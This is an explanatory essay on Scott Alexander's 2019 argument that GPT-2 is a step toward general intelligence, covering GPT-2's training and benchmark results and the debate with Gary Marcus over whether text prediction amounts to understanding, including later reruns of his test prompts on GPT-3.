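# Scott Alexander's "GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence" argument

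## What GPT-2 was and what it could do in February 2019

Scott Alexander is the pen name of a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area who wrote Slate Star Codex, a blog on science, medicine, philosophy and politics, from 2013 to 2020. GPT-2 was a program that the company OpenAI had trained only to predict the next word of a text. In a February 2019 post titled "GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence", Alexander argued that it was doing a weaker version of what human minds do. He thought it did this worse because it was less powerful than a brain, not because it was "doing a different thing" (reprinted in SSC Podcast, 2019). He therefore saw it as a step toward general intelligence, the ability to learn and reason across many kinds of task as people do.

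Alexander made the point more modestly a year later in *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (Slate Star Codex, 2020). He described GPT-2 as a general pattern-recognition program whose input and output happen to be text, so anyone who can turn a problem into text can try the program on it. To judge either version of his argument, readers need to know how such a program works and how well GPT-2 performed.

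### Next-word prediction

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of one) that might come next. Its vocabulary is fixed at 50,257 tokens, and the probabilities across all of them add up to 1. *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, a companion post on Slate Star Codex from the same week, uses the example "I'm going to the restaurant to get a bite to ___". A good language model gives "eat" a high probability here, "drink" a much lower one, and "parliament" one close to zero.

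The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers in its neural network, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. Before training the parameters are random and so the predictions are useless. Training repeats one cycle a great many times. The training software runs a stretch of real text through the network, notes what probability the network gave to each token that actually came next, and computes a single number for the error, called the loss:

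L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

The loss is the average of −log p over the N tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. This value is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a confident mistake adds far more to the loss than a hesitant one.

Suppose the text ends "bite to eat", and the model gave these three words probabilities of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.80. (The numbers are invented.) The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.69 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 1.07. The software then uses calculus to find which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, and shifts each one slightly in that direction. If the model now gives "eat" a probability of 0.90 and the other two probabilities stay the same, the last term falls to 0.11 and the loss to 1.03. Nobody has to label the text, because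 it already contains the right answers.

Another reason to use the logarithm is that adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities. The product of the three original probabilities, 0.04, is the probability that the model gave to the whole phrase, so a model with a low loss gives real text, taken as a whole, a high probability. Researchers often report the loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.07 gives a perplexity of 2.9, which means that the model was on average about as uncertain as someone choosing among three equally likely words.

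A model that predicts text can also write it. The user supplies an opening, or prompt. The program computes the probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the longer text through the network again. It can always pick the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw at random from the k most probable (top-k sampling). After "I have a little", the model might give "sister" a probability of 0.30 and "problem" 0.20. With k set to 2, the program discards every other token, rescales these two to 0.60 and 0.40, and draws one. If it draws "problem", it next predicts what follows "I have a little problem". It writes an essay by repeating this step several hundred times, without ever revising an earlier word.

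### The model and its training text

The approach behind GPT-2 was not new in 2019. OpenAI mostly increased the size of the network and the variety of the text. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes GPT-2 as a transformer, a type of neural network in which the calculation at each point in a text can draw on earlier points, up to a limit. GPT-2's limit was 1,024 tokens, twice that of its predecessor, GPT. It had 1.542 billion parameters arranged in 48 layers. OpenAI also trained three smaller models on the same text, with 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, the smallest of them equivalent to the original GPT.

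Earlier researchers had mostly trained language models on one kind of writing, such as news, Wikipedia or novels. Radford and colleagues wanted as many kinds as possible, but found that the large public scrapes of the web contained a lot of gibberish. They therefore relied on users of Reddit, a discussion site, to filter pages, collecting only those linked from posts with at least three "karma", the site's measure of approval. This gave them 45 million links. After removing duplicates and cleaning up, they had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, which they named WebText. They left out Wikipedia because so many test sets draw on it that high scores would have been hard to interpret.

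Even the largest model could have learned more from this text. Its predictions on pages held back from training were still improving with more training time.

### Tasks posed as text to continue

The results that caught Alexander's attention were "zero-shot", meaning that GPT-2 had not been trained on examples prepared for the tasks it was tested on. It had been trained only to predict the next word, and testers could tell it what to do only through the wording of the prompt.

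A text predictor can learn to translate or answer questions partly because the web is full of people doing these things. One page in WebText gives the phrase "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement" and follows it with an English version, "Patented without government warranty". A model that can translate will predict the second phrase better than one that cannot.

Radford and colleagues also give a more general argument. A training example for translation can be written as a single string containing an instruction, the English sentence and then the French one. Ordinary supervised training would compute the loss only on the French, while next-word prediction computes it on the whole string. A model with the lowest possible loss on the whole string would therefore also have the lowest possible loss on the translation. This seems right, but it applies to a perfect predictor and doesn't show that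 training can get a real network close enough to perform the tasks. In preliminary trials with neatly formatted strings, sufficiently large models did learn the tasks, though much more slowly than under direct supervision. The team could only speculate that the same would happen with messy web pages, and they used the zero-shot tests to check.

GPT-2 did best on the tests closest to its training. It beat the best published results on seven of eight standard language-modeling datasets, including results from models trained on the kind of text being tested. One of the seven was LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, which uses only passages where people need a long stretch of context to get the word. GPT-2 cut the perplexity from 99.8 to 8.6 and got 63% of the words right, against an earlier best of 59%. OpenAI put human accuracy above 95% in its public announcement of 14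 February, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The exception was the One Billion Word Benchmark, where GPT-2's perplexity of 42 was nearly double the record of 22. Its sentences are shuffled, which destroys the long-range structure that GPT-2 was good at using.

GPT-2 also scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense that requires working out what an ambiguous word refers to. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score above 92%. The test has only 273 items, so a few lucky guesses could affect the score.

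The other tasks looked less like plain prediction, and here the record is much more mixed.

To test **reading comprehension**, Radford and colleagues gave GPT-2 a document, a conversation about it, and the marker "A:" where the next answer belonged. GPT-2 scored 55 on F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how much an answer's words overlap with those of a reference answer. That equaled or beat three of four baseline systems, all of which had trained on more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs that GPT-2 was not trained on. The best supervised system was close to the human score of 89. Radford and colleagues found that GPT-2 often relied on crude rules of thumb, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the document.

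To get a summary, OpenAI put "TL;DR:" after a news article, because on the internet that abbreviation of "too long; didn't read" usually comes before a summary. GPT-2 then generated 100 tokens, and the first three sentences were kept. These summaries averaged 21.4 on ROUGE, which measures overlap with summaries written by people. Three sentences picked at random from the article score 21.0, and the first three score 31.6, so GPT-2 was practically worthless as a summarizer. It also confused details, such as how many cars had been in a crash. But without "TL;DR:" the score dropped to 15.0, so those six characters did move the model toward a different kind of writing.

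**Translation** produced the strangest result. The prompt held several pairs in the form "English sentence = French sentence", followed by one more English sentence and an equals sign. Going into French, GPT-2 scored 5 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation, which is slightly worse than replacing each word from a bilingual word list. Going from French into English, it scored 11.5, ahead of some earlier systems that had also learned without translated examples but far below the 33.5 of the best of them. The translations were poor, but the team was surprised that GPT-2 could translate at all, because they had deliberately removed non-English pages from WebText. When they searched WebText for remaining French, they found about 10 megabytes, which was one part in 4,000 of the whole and about 500 times less than earlier work of this kind had used.

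For **question answering**, the prompt again began with a few example pairs, and GPT-2 had to answer factual questions from what its parameters had retained. It got 4.1% right, while systems that could look things up in documents got 30 to 50%. Radford, who had thought he was good at trivia, tried 100 of the questions under the same conditions and claimed 17 correct answers, though he admitted that he had actually got 14. GPT-2 tended to be more accurate when it assigned its answer a higher probability, and it was right on 63% of the 1% of questions where it was most confident. It correctly named Charles Darwin as the author of *The Origin of Species*, with a probability of 83%, but wrongly named Montana as the state on Montana's western border, with a probability of 52%.

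"Zero-shot" is a slightly generous label for GPT-2's translation and question answering, because the prompts contained worked examples. Researchers would now call this few-shot prompting. The model's parameters did not change, however, so any ability it showed was already there when training ended.

### Size and memorization

The four models differed in little but size, so a comparison of their scores gives some idea of what size contributed.

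| Parameters | LAMBADA, perplexity (lower is better) | LAMBADA, accuracy | Children's Book Test, common nouns | One Billion Word, perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 35.1 | 46.0% | 87.7% | 75.2 |
| 345 million | 15.6 | 55.5% | 92.4% | 55.7 |
| 762 million | 10.9 | 60.1% | 93.5% | 44.6 |
| 1,542 million | 8.6 | 63.2% | 93.3% | 42.2 |

(The Children's Book Test asks which of ten words fills a gap in a story. People get 96% of the common nouns.)

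Radford and colleagues describe the improvement across tasks as log-linear, meaning that each doubling of model size adds about the same amount to the score. Scores did generally rise with size, but not quite that steadily. On LAMBADA, the gain in accuracy per doubling shrank from about six percentage points among the smallest models to three among the largest. On the Children's Book Test, the largest model did no better than the one half its size, perhaps because there was little room left to improve. Accuracy on factual questions rose more steeply. The smallest model did no better than a rule that gives one stock answer to every "who" question and another to every "where" question, which gets 1% right, while the largest answered 5.3 times as many questions correctly as the smallest. OpenAI expected more data and computing power to raise the scores further, a hunch that its researchers developed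 into measured scaling laws in 2020.

The team checked whether the test material was in GPT-2's training data by searching WebText for every run of eight words in the test sets of the common language-modeling benchmarks. On average, 3.2% of the runs turned up, less than the test sets' overlap with the benchmarks' own training sets. When the team dropped every LAMBADA item with any overlap, accuracy fell from 63.2% to 62.9%. In the reading test, some of the news articles were in WebText and added up to one point to the score, but the questions and answers could not have been there, because they came out after the team stopped collecting text for WebText. Verbatim copying thus explains very little of the results. However, a search for exact matches would miss paraphrases, and the team wanted better methods for finding near-duplicates.

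Their own verdict on the zero-shot results was that for practical purposes they were "still far from use-able".

### The samples and the release

Most readers in February 2019 saw samples of GPT-2's writing before they saw its benchmark scores. The best-known sample was a news story about the discovery of talking unicorns, which stayed coherent for several paragraphs. OpenAI disclosed that it had picked its published samples by hand. Getting a good one took a few tries. About half the attempts were reasonable on subjects widely discussed on the web, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, but the model could do badly on technical or obscure subjects. Its failures included repetition, abrupt changes of topic, and descriptions of fires burning under water. Alexander quoted a battle scene with Legolas and Gimli in his companion post on Slate Star Codex and found the scene dreamlike.

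OpenAI at first released only the smallest model because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce spam and misleading news. It released the 345-million-parameter version in May 2019 and the full model in November. Until November, most outsiders knew the full model only through the scores and samples OpenAI had chosen to publish.

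## The argument: text prediction as a weaker form of what brains do

Alexander made his argument in two posts a day apart. The first, "Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?", came out on 18 February 2019, four days after OpenAI announced GPT-2, and is mostly about why GPT-2's writing reads like a dream. The second replied to a machine learning researcher who had found the first unimpressive.

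### GPT-2 and the dreaming brain

The first post opens with a sample about the American Civil War. The prompt asked for the reasons for the war "for today's homework assignment", and GPT-2 wrote two rambling paragraphs that mentioned slavery, states' rights, Gettysburg and the Confederate flag. Commenters on Slate Star Codex thought it sounded like a student padding an essay to reach a word count, which suggests that GPT-2 had responded to the word "homework". Alexander concluded more broadly that "modeling language necessarily involves modeling the world". A program might start by learning that texts about the Civil War often contain the word "Confederate", but he thought GPT-2 had developed a rudimentary understanding of the war from such facts.

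That is generous, because GPT-2's essay never explained how any of the causes it listed led to fighting, and it credited Thomas Jefferson with John Adams's well-known remark about the Constitution. It did include the kinds of names and disputes that belong in such an essay, and it read as if a reluctant student had written it.

The Tolkien battle scene has similar strengths and faults. The prompt mentioned only Legolas, Gimli and some orcs. GPT-2 added Aragorn, Gandalf, a long fight and speeches about never forgetting it. But Gimli, who is a dwarf, assures a dwarf that he is in good hands, and Gimli is in the thick of the battle without taking part in it. Then Frodo wakes up in Rivendell and there are two Rings. Alexander called this a dream sequence and meant it fairly literally. He thought GPT-2 wrote this way because it worked the same way as a dreaming brain.

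Alexander relied on predictive processing, the neuroscience theory that the brain works largely by predicting its sensory input and correcting its errors. On this theory, people acquire concepts because concepts improve their predictions. Someone who hears chirping and forms the concept "bird" can predict that a winged animal is nearby, and that the chirping will stop if they shoot it with an arrow. Language would be a special case, as when most readers complete "Luke, I am your ___" before consciously considering it. Alexander granted that it would be an exaggeration to say the brain only predicts.

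A waking brain checks its predictions against the senses but stops doing so in dreams, according to the neuroscientists Hobson, Hong and Friston, whom Alexander quotes. GPT-2 likewise continues a prompt with nothing outside the text to correct it. The lack of correction doesn't explain why the result is so strange, since a math teacher who is also Aragorn is a very poor prediction. Alexander tried three explanations and admitted that he did not fully understand two of them.

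Hobson and colleagues think the brain sets accuracy aside during sleep to simplify a model of the world that has grown too complicated during the day. Alexander objected that simplicity is worthless without accuracy, giving the example of the theory that the world is a uniform gray void, which is very simple but false. Some machine learning researchers pointed him to Boltzmann machines and the wake-sleep algorithm, older methods in which a network alternates between learning from real data and generating its own. Neither idea applies to GPT-2. Its parameters stay fixed while it writes, so writing doesn't simplify its model, and it was trained only on real text.

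His remaining suggestion was that this is how bad prediction machines sound. Keeping track of characters and settings may be the hardest part of predicting a story, and so the first thing a weak predictor gets wrong, whether it is GPT-2 or a brain running at 5% of its capacity overnight. This is the most plausible of the three suggestions, because later language models also write stories with nothing outside the text to correct them, yet they keep the plot straight for much longer. But it makes the comparison much less interesting. If any weak predictor produces dreamlike text, the resemblance shows that GPT-2 was weak but is little evidence about whether it worked like a brain.

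### The ladder of plagiarists

The researcher who wrote to Alexander still thought GPT-2 was a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher" that blended up the internet and served it back as a slightly unappetizing slurry. Alexander was tempted to reply that the same was true of the researcher's mother, and in the text reprinted by the Slate Star Codex Podcast (2019), he argues that this reply would have been accurate.

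Alexander imagines a series of plagiarists, each more careful than the last. The most careless copies "The mitochondria is the powerhouse of the cell" word for word. Another changes a few words, such as "powerhouse" to "energy dynamo". A third also rearranges the sentence. The most careful keeps only the idea and puts it in new words, which nobody calls plagiarism. Alexander thought GPT-2 wrote battle scenes in this last way, by distilling many of them into the concept of a battle scene and building a new one from it. He thought people do the same, and that "the difference is how finely we blend it".

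The ladder is persuasive because each step looks small, but the last step is different in kind. A plagiarist who knows English well but no biology can swap words and reorder clauses. To restate the point about mitochondria correctly in wholly new words, a writer has to know which restatements are true. Alexander's argument depends on that knowledge coming from more of the same blending, which he assumes.

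In *GPT-2 as step toward general intelligence*, Alexander (2019) then considered several ways in which people might seem to do more than this. On originality, he pointed out that most fantasy novels copy Tolkien or *A Song of Ice and Fire*, and that Tolkien also blended his sources, but drew on a wider range of history, art and experience. He argued that scientists find patterns in nature that nobody has seen before, so Einstein was a very good pattern-recognizer. On deep understanding, he noted that GPT-2 already had "faculties" that nobody had taught it, such as counting from one to five, matching a phrase to its acronym, and writing poetry. He thought human reason was another such faculty, which AI systems did not yet have but could learn.

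This works against anyone who thinks original ideas come from nowhere, but less well against a critic who says that Einstein also derived the consequences of an assumption and checked whether they held. One can call that pattern recognition too, but then the term covers all thinking, and saying that GPT-2 does it is uninformative. The critics' word "just" is also unclear. *Against LLM Reductionism*, a later essay that quotes Alexander's reply, points out that people who call a language model "just" a pattern matcher may mean that it only memorizes, that it cannot cope with unfamiliar problems, or that it cannot plan. Some of these claims could be true while others are false.

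Alexander's most ambitious example concerns P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly. He imagines a pattern-recognition program with near-infinite computing power and training data, including many proofs, that becomes extremely good at predicting the next step of any proof. He suggests that the simplest model that could do this would have the same structure as mathematics itself, or as the brains of mathematicians. Someone then types in "P != NP", and the program predicts one step after another until it has a proof. Alexander concludes that the program would still be a brute-force pattern matcher, and that at a high enough level this is what intelligence is.

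The example is coherent, but it shows only what an ideal predictor could do. Training finds a model that predicts well, which is not guaranteed to be the simplest one. The result also depends on what the program predicts. If it has learned to continue whatever people write about P ≠ NP, its best prediction may well be a failed proof attempt, because people have mostly written failed attempts. Alexander avoids this by having it predict the steps of proofs, where the next step is correct by definition.

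### The argument in steps

The two posts are informal, and Alexander never lists his premises. Put in order, they come to roughly this:

1. A program that learns only to predict text acquires abilities that nobody built into it.
2. Human brains acquire their abilities through the same kind of process, and are better at it because they are more powerful.
3. More power would therefore bring such a program more of the general ability that people have.

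Conclusion: GPT-2 is a step toward general intelligence.

Alexander states the claims about abilities and brains outright, but only partly states the one about power. He writes that GPT-2 does worse than a person because it is less powerful, and that AI systems can learn the faculties they lack. But his one example of a much stronger system has near-infinite resources, so it doesn't show what ten or a thousand times more computing power would achieve. He gives no dates and never says that size alone would be enough, which is the scaling hypothesis that others soon defended. OpenAI was more definite about the near future, since it expected more data and computing power to improve scores. Alexander denied that he was trying to talk GPT-2 up and wrote that he was "trying to play down humans."

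The word "power" is also ambiguous. It could mean more parameters, more training text, more computation, or a better design, and a brain might be ahead on some of these and behind on others. If GPT-2's main limitation was that it learned only from text, making it larger would not necessarily overcome that.

On the other hand, the argument may depend less on the comparison with brains than Alexander thought. If prediction produces abilities, and better prediction produces more of them, a large enough program could become general even if it worked nothing like a person. The comparison supports this by offering one case where prediction has already produced general intelligence. Refuting the comparison would remove that support, but would not show that larger models must stop improving.

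### Abilities and copies

GPT-2's zero-shot results are the main evidence from 2019 that prediction produces abilities. These abilities were untaught in the sense that OpenAI programmed none of them, but "untaught" is a little strong, since the web is full of examples to learn from.

GPT-2 sometimes copied its training text, and a skeptic could still say that it mostly did so and belonged low on the ladder. Language models of its generation occasionally reproduced more than 1,000 words in a row from their training text. They were also less inventive than human writers over short stretches, such as pairs of grammatically related words. Yet the overall structure of their sentences was new at least as often as in text by people. GPT-2's new material was usually sound in grammar and word formation, but its meaning went wrong fairly often, for instance when it contradicted itself. GPT-2 had therefore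 got well past the plagiarist who swaps a few words, but it could not reliably change all the words and keep the idea intact, as the last plagiarist does.

Other experiments show that this kind of training can take a network from memorizing to following a rule. *Against LLM Reductionism* describes a 2023 experiment by Nanda and colleagues, who trained a tiny transformer on modular addition, with numbers wrapping around at 113 the way hours wrap around at 12 on a clock (where 9 + 5 = 2). The network soon got the training examples right but kept failing on new ones, as if it had memorized the answers. Much later, its errors on new sums suddenly dropped to almost nothing. When the researchers examined the network, they found that it had learned, without being given the method, to represent numbers as rotations around a circle and add them by combining the rotations. However, this network was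 trained only on addition, and a model trained on the whole web has much less pressure to find an exact rule for any one thing.

The same essay reports a test closer to Alexander's claim that modeling language involves modeling the world. In 2022 Li and colleagues trained a GPT-style model on written records of moves in the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board inside the model, and when they altered it, the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. So text prediction can produce a model of what the text is about. Alexander's claim that it "necessarily" does so is harder to defend, because Othello has only 64 squares and fixed rules, unlike real-world subjects such as the Civil War.

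More recent models can do something like the last plagiarist's trick in reverse, recovering the idea of a passage after most of its words have been replaced. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most of the nouns, verbs and other content words in passages with invented ones, leaving word order, numbers, and endings such as "-ing". They then asked language models to translate these into English. From a passage about "sprarb phlaint" and "strith phlaint", Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered the point that federal law overrides state law in the United States. Its translation used cigarettes as the example where the original used hearing-aid labels, which suggests that it reconstructed the passage rather than recalling it.

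To rule out memory, the researchers used a sports report published on the day of the test. Gemini correctly turned "he dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs" into "he had 88 receptions for 884 yards", and inferred a one-year contract for $12 million. It also named the wrong teams and translated seven years of "relative mediocrity" as "steady growth", nearly the opposite. The researchers chose these examples, so they don't show how often Gemini succeeds. They do show a model combining the form of a sentence with what it has learned about football contracts, and guessing plausibly when those don't determine the meaning.

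Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas conclude that pattern matching is "a key ingredient" of real intelligence, not an alternative to it. This is close to Alexander's view but weaker, because it allows that intelligence may need other ingredients too. In 2019 he suggested that enough pattern matching is intelligence.

### Prediction in brains and in models

People plainly predict words as they listen and read, but it is much less clear that GPT-2 uses the same process. One difference appears in Alexander's example of the bird, where a person can shoot the arrow and find out whether the chirping stops. GPT-2 could not act on anything and see the result.

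Neuroscientists have since compared brains and language models more directly. They record brain activity while people read or listen to sentences, run the same sentences through a model, and test whether the model's internal activity predicts the recordings. For GPT-2 and similar models, the predictions are well above chance. This is good evidence that brains and models track some of the same features of language, but weaker evidence that they compute those features in the same way, since different procedures can produce similar results. The studies also cover only how people process sentences, while Alexander's claim extended to reason and scientific discovery.

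A model's mistakes sometimes reveal how it works. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was much better at decoding ciphers that shift each letter by thirteen places, which are common on the internet, than ciphers that use most other shifts. A person who understands the rule can apply it to a shift of two just as well, and probably faster. GPT-4 had learned something about such ciphers, but its accuracy depended on how often people had written about them.

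Another objection is that words in a language model connect only to other words. Gary Marcus argued something similar in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, denying that prediction amounts to understanding. Alexander had already answered this objection in *Meaningful*, a short dialogue on Slate Star Codex. A child says that an AI doesn't understand water because it knows only how words relate to each other. A chemist says the child doesn't understand water either, because she knows only how sights and feelings relate and has never heard of H2O. Two angels are just as condescending about the chemists. Alexander explained in the comments that each kind of knowledge can map onto another, but none is the "Real Thing" in which the rest are grounded.

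This undercuts the idea that the senses give people direct access to what water is, but a practical difference remains. The child has several sources of information about water and can check one against another. If she reads in a book that water is dry, she can put her hand in some, whereas GPT-2 could only compare that claim with other text.

People learn from far less language than GPT-2 does, which is a more serious difficulty for the claim about brains. At six characters a word, GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text come to nearly 7 billion words. A child who hears 30,000 words a day, a generous estimate, has heard about 110 million by the age of ten. That is about 60 times fewer, yet the child can hold a conversation and keep track of who is in it. If people and GPT-2 learn in the same way and people merely have more power, that power must include learning far more from each sentence,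 which starts to look like a different way of learning.

Readers of Slate Star Codex argued about this under the dialogue. One, daneelssoul, pointed out that students can learn Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers by reading about it, because they treat the text as instructions, while GPT-2 would use it only as another example of English usage. Another, Mr. Doolittle, replied that there are no "blank slate" humans to compare GPT-2 with, because anyone able to read the text has already had millions of experiences that prepared them for it.

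Later models support part of that reply. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas had a language model play *The Gostak*, a text adventure game written in an invented vocabulary. Without web access, models could not say beforehand what the words meant. After playing briefly with no human help, the model began to work out roughly the right meanings. A system that has already read an enormous amount can therefore learn something new from very little, much as an adult does. But this learning happens after training, and the child's advantage is that she needs so little language to reach that point.

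People may still spend much of their time doing something close to what GPT-2 did, as Sarah Constantin argued in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019). GPT-2's samples seem fine when skimmed, and their faults appear only on a careful reading. In the unicorn story, the animals have a distinctive horn and, one sentence later, four horns. They may also have originated when humans met unicorns, which would require unicorns to exist already. Constantin also criticized the GPT-2 passage that closed Alexander's first post. In it, GPT-2 describes itself as a step toward language systems "without task-specific training data" and adds "that is", with no explicit rules for producing text. "That is" should introduce a restatement, but these are two different things. Alexander had found the passage boring and remarkable only for its source.

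Her essay counts against his argument because it suggests that the samples impressed people who weren't reading closely. A commenter on his dialogue similarly argued that the viewer supplies much of the pattern, giving the example of a camera whose face detector had found a face in a campfire. But her essay also supports his argument. If people often read, and perhaps write, by following the general drift of the words, then a good deal of ordinary human language is not much better than GPT-2's, which is what he meant by playing down humans. Her title limits this support, since it implies that people do something more when they concentrate.

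Another possibility is that readers correct a unicorn's extra horns without noticing, as they routinely do with a repeated "the". If so, a reader who misses the contradiction has a more consistent picture of the scene than GPT-2 did. One could test this by asking people who had skimmed the story to retell it. If they describe ordinary one-horned unicorns, they were relying on a model of the world that GPT-2's text did not contain.

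## Gary Marcus's objection and the exchange with Alexander

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, argued in January 2020 that GPT-2 had no model of the world at all. His article, in the online AI magazine *The Gradient*, was a response to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, rather than to Alexander. Sutskever had told *The New Yorker* that if a machine like GPT-2 could predict the next word perfectly, "that would be the equivalent of understanding". Marcus mentioned Alexander's argument only once, as a podcast from the blog "StatStarCodex", in a list of signs that GPT-2 had become famous.

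### GPT-2 as a test of the blank slate

Marcus placed GPT-2 in an old dispute about where knowledge comes from. Nativists, among whom he counts Kant, Noam Chomsky and himself, hold that minds start out with a good deal of structure, such as a universal grammar or basic ways of representing objects, space and time. Empiricists, whom he associates with John Locke, hold that nearly all knowledge comes from experience. GPT-2 seemed to him about as close to a blank slate as anyone could build. OpenAI had given it a general-purpose network and text to learn from, but no grammar, no concept of a noun and no prior knowledge of objects. If such a system could really converse and reason, it would challenge nativism.

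Marcus granted that GPT-2 almost always wrote grammatical sentences, kept to the topic and characters of the prompt, handled typos, and sometimes got facts right. For example, it continued "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", although nobody had given it a table matching cities to languages.

But GPT-2 could not follow simple events. When Marcus's prompt put two trophies on a table and added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It counted 24 cookies on four plates with one cookie each. It also wrote that someone who grew up on the Greek island of Mykonos spoke fluent Creole. Marcus tried five places that he presumed had less written about them online, and GPT-2 gave the right language only for Figueres, in Spain. One of the others was Hamburg, Germany's second-largest city, where GPT-2 made the speaker fluent in English, so a shortage of text can't be the whole explanation.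 GPT-2 scored about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark that Marcus had introduced at a conference the month before. He gave no human or chance score for comparison, so the result shows only that GPT-2 got most of the items wrong.

Marcus disagreed with Sutskever, arguing that prediction is only one part of comprehension because people constantly understand words they did not predict. Shakespeare's audience could follow the comparison to a summer's day without predicting it. Understanding the sentence about the trophies requires working out what is now on the table, not just expecting a number to come next.

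That is a good description of what people do, but it doesn't refute Sutskever. The Shakespeare example shows that someone can understand without predicting, but Sutskever claimed that perfect prediction would be enough for understanding. The trophy example doesn't refute him either, because a perfect predictor would have answered "three". GPT-2 failed at both prediction and comprehension, which leaves open whether a system could succeed at one and fail at the other.

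Marcus concluded that GPT-2 had been "a monumental experiment in Locke's hypothesis, and so far it has failed", and that it was time to consider investing in "different approaches". This is a broad conclusion to draw from one model. His tests show what GPT-2 lacked, but not whether a larger network, more text or built-in structure would supply it. GPT-2 was also an odd test of Locke's hypothesis, since Locke's learner has senses and can act. Marcus called it absurd to excuse GPT-2 because it had only text, since readers understand "For sale: baby shoes, never worn" without any pictures. However, those readers already know about babies and shoes from years of experience.

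The blogger nostalgebraist had already answered an earlier version of Marcus's criticism in late 2019, drawing on Marcus's own work. In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus surveyed 21 neural networks that modeled the English past tense and found that the best of them in effect implemented a rule, such as adding "-ed" to any verb, sometimes without their designers noticing. By 2019 he was objecting that networks like GPT-2 have no direct way to build the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts. Nostalgebraist replied that GPT-2 could write long passages in which verbs agreed and clauses nested correctly, so either it had found an indirect way to combine parts into wholes or fluent writing does not require one. He complained that linguists were arguing about the path to AI when either result should have fascinated them.

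A year later nostalgebraist took some of this back. The essay had suggested that the transformer design was specially suited to language, but OpenAI's research in 2020 made that less likely by showing that the same design also did well on images, video and mathematics. The essay had also exaggerated how closely modern networks resembled what Marcus wanted in 2001, which was for designers to build in a lot of human knowledge. Nostalgebraist still thought that GPT-2 was valuable evidence about language. The correction makes that evidence more awkward for nativists, since a general-purpose design that learns grammar relies less on innate structure than one designed for language. It doesn't explain how children learn language from so much less text.

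### The prompts run again

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, criticized it that August in *MIT Technology Review*, calling it a "bloviator". In one of their examples, the prompt describes someone with a cold who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continues with "You are now dead."

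Alexander took up both sets of examples in June 2022 in *My Bet*, a post on his new blog, Astral Codex Ten. He had predicted that better models would soon fix the mistakes of the image generator DALL-E, and some readers asked why he was so confident. He answered that he had seen this before. Marcus would list things a model could not do, a bigger model would do them, and Marcus would find slightly harder things.

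To illustrate, Alexander gave what he described as an advanced version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed. It correctly counted three trophies and four cookies, and it had a speaker from Mykonos speak Greek. Alexander scored it at five to seven out of nine, depending on how strictly he judged the answers. In one doubtful answer, a speaker from Trenton, New Jersey, was fluent in Spanish. Alexander defended this by arguing that Americans don't tell each other that they speak fluent English. In another, someone left their keys in a pub and went home, and the model's completion put the keys "in my purse". When Alexander rephrased this as a plain question, the model answered that the keys were on the table in the bar.

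He then gave the newer GPT-3 six prompts that the original had failed and scored it 4.5 out of 6. It earned half a point on a prompt about a lawyer with a stained suit who decides to wear a bathing suit to court. The model noted that this would not normally be appropriate, then suggested how to persuade the judge. It earned nothing on a prompt about buying a present for Jack, who already has a top. The model's completion was "He will like a bottom."

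Alexander allowed that Marcus might still be right that people have some kind of intelligence these models lack. But he argued that none of Marcus's examples had identified it, because the next model kept getting them right.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that the models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly. He saw no reason to think that they had acquired a world model, an internal representation of things, places and causes that a system can use to draw inferences. He said that having more data about which words people put together made it harder to get wrong answers from them, but that he and Davis still could. Davis had just asked GPT-3 when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, adding the instruction, popular at the time, to think step by step. GPT-3 wrote that a new cow takes nine months to be born, and gave nine months as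 the answer.

The cow is a good example because the steps are orderly but the conclusion is absurd. Still, Marcus treated failures as evidence that a world model was missing and gave successes almost no weight. If wrong answers about trophies counted against GPT-2, right ones should count at least a little in favor of its successor. He could reasonably reply that a system with a world model would be reliable, and this one plainly wasn't.

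### What the rerun can show

Fifteen prompts is a very small sample, and Alexander had picked only prompts that earlier models got wrong. Davis pointed out that this method can detect improvement but not decline. A model whose answers vary from one run to the next would also get some of its old failures right without having improved.

In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) ran 80 prompts from their 2020 collection on a newer version of GPT-3, including some that the model had originally passed. Under strict grading, it passed 50%, compared with 45% two years earlier. The newer version went off topic much less, but it did worse on some prompts. In 2020, GPT-3 correctly answered that if two of six frogs leave a log and three join, seven remain, but the 2022 version answered five. In three stories about a restaurant that forgot to bring a soup spoon, it suggested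 a fork.

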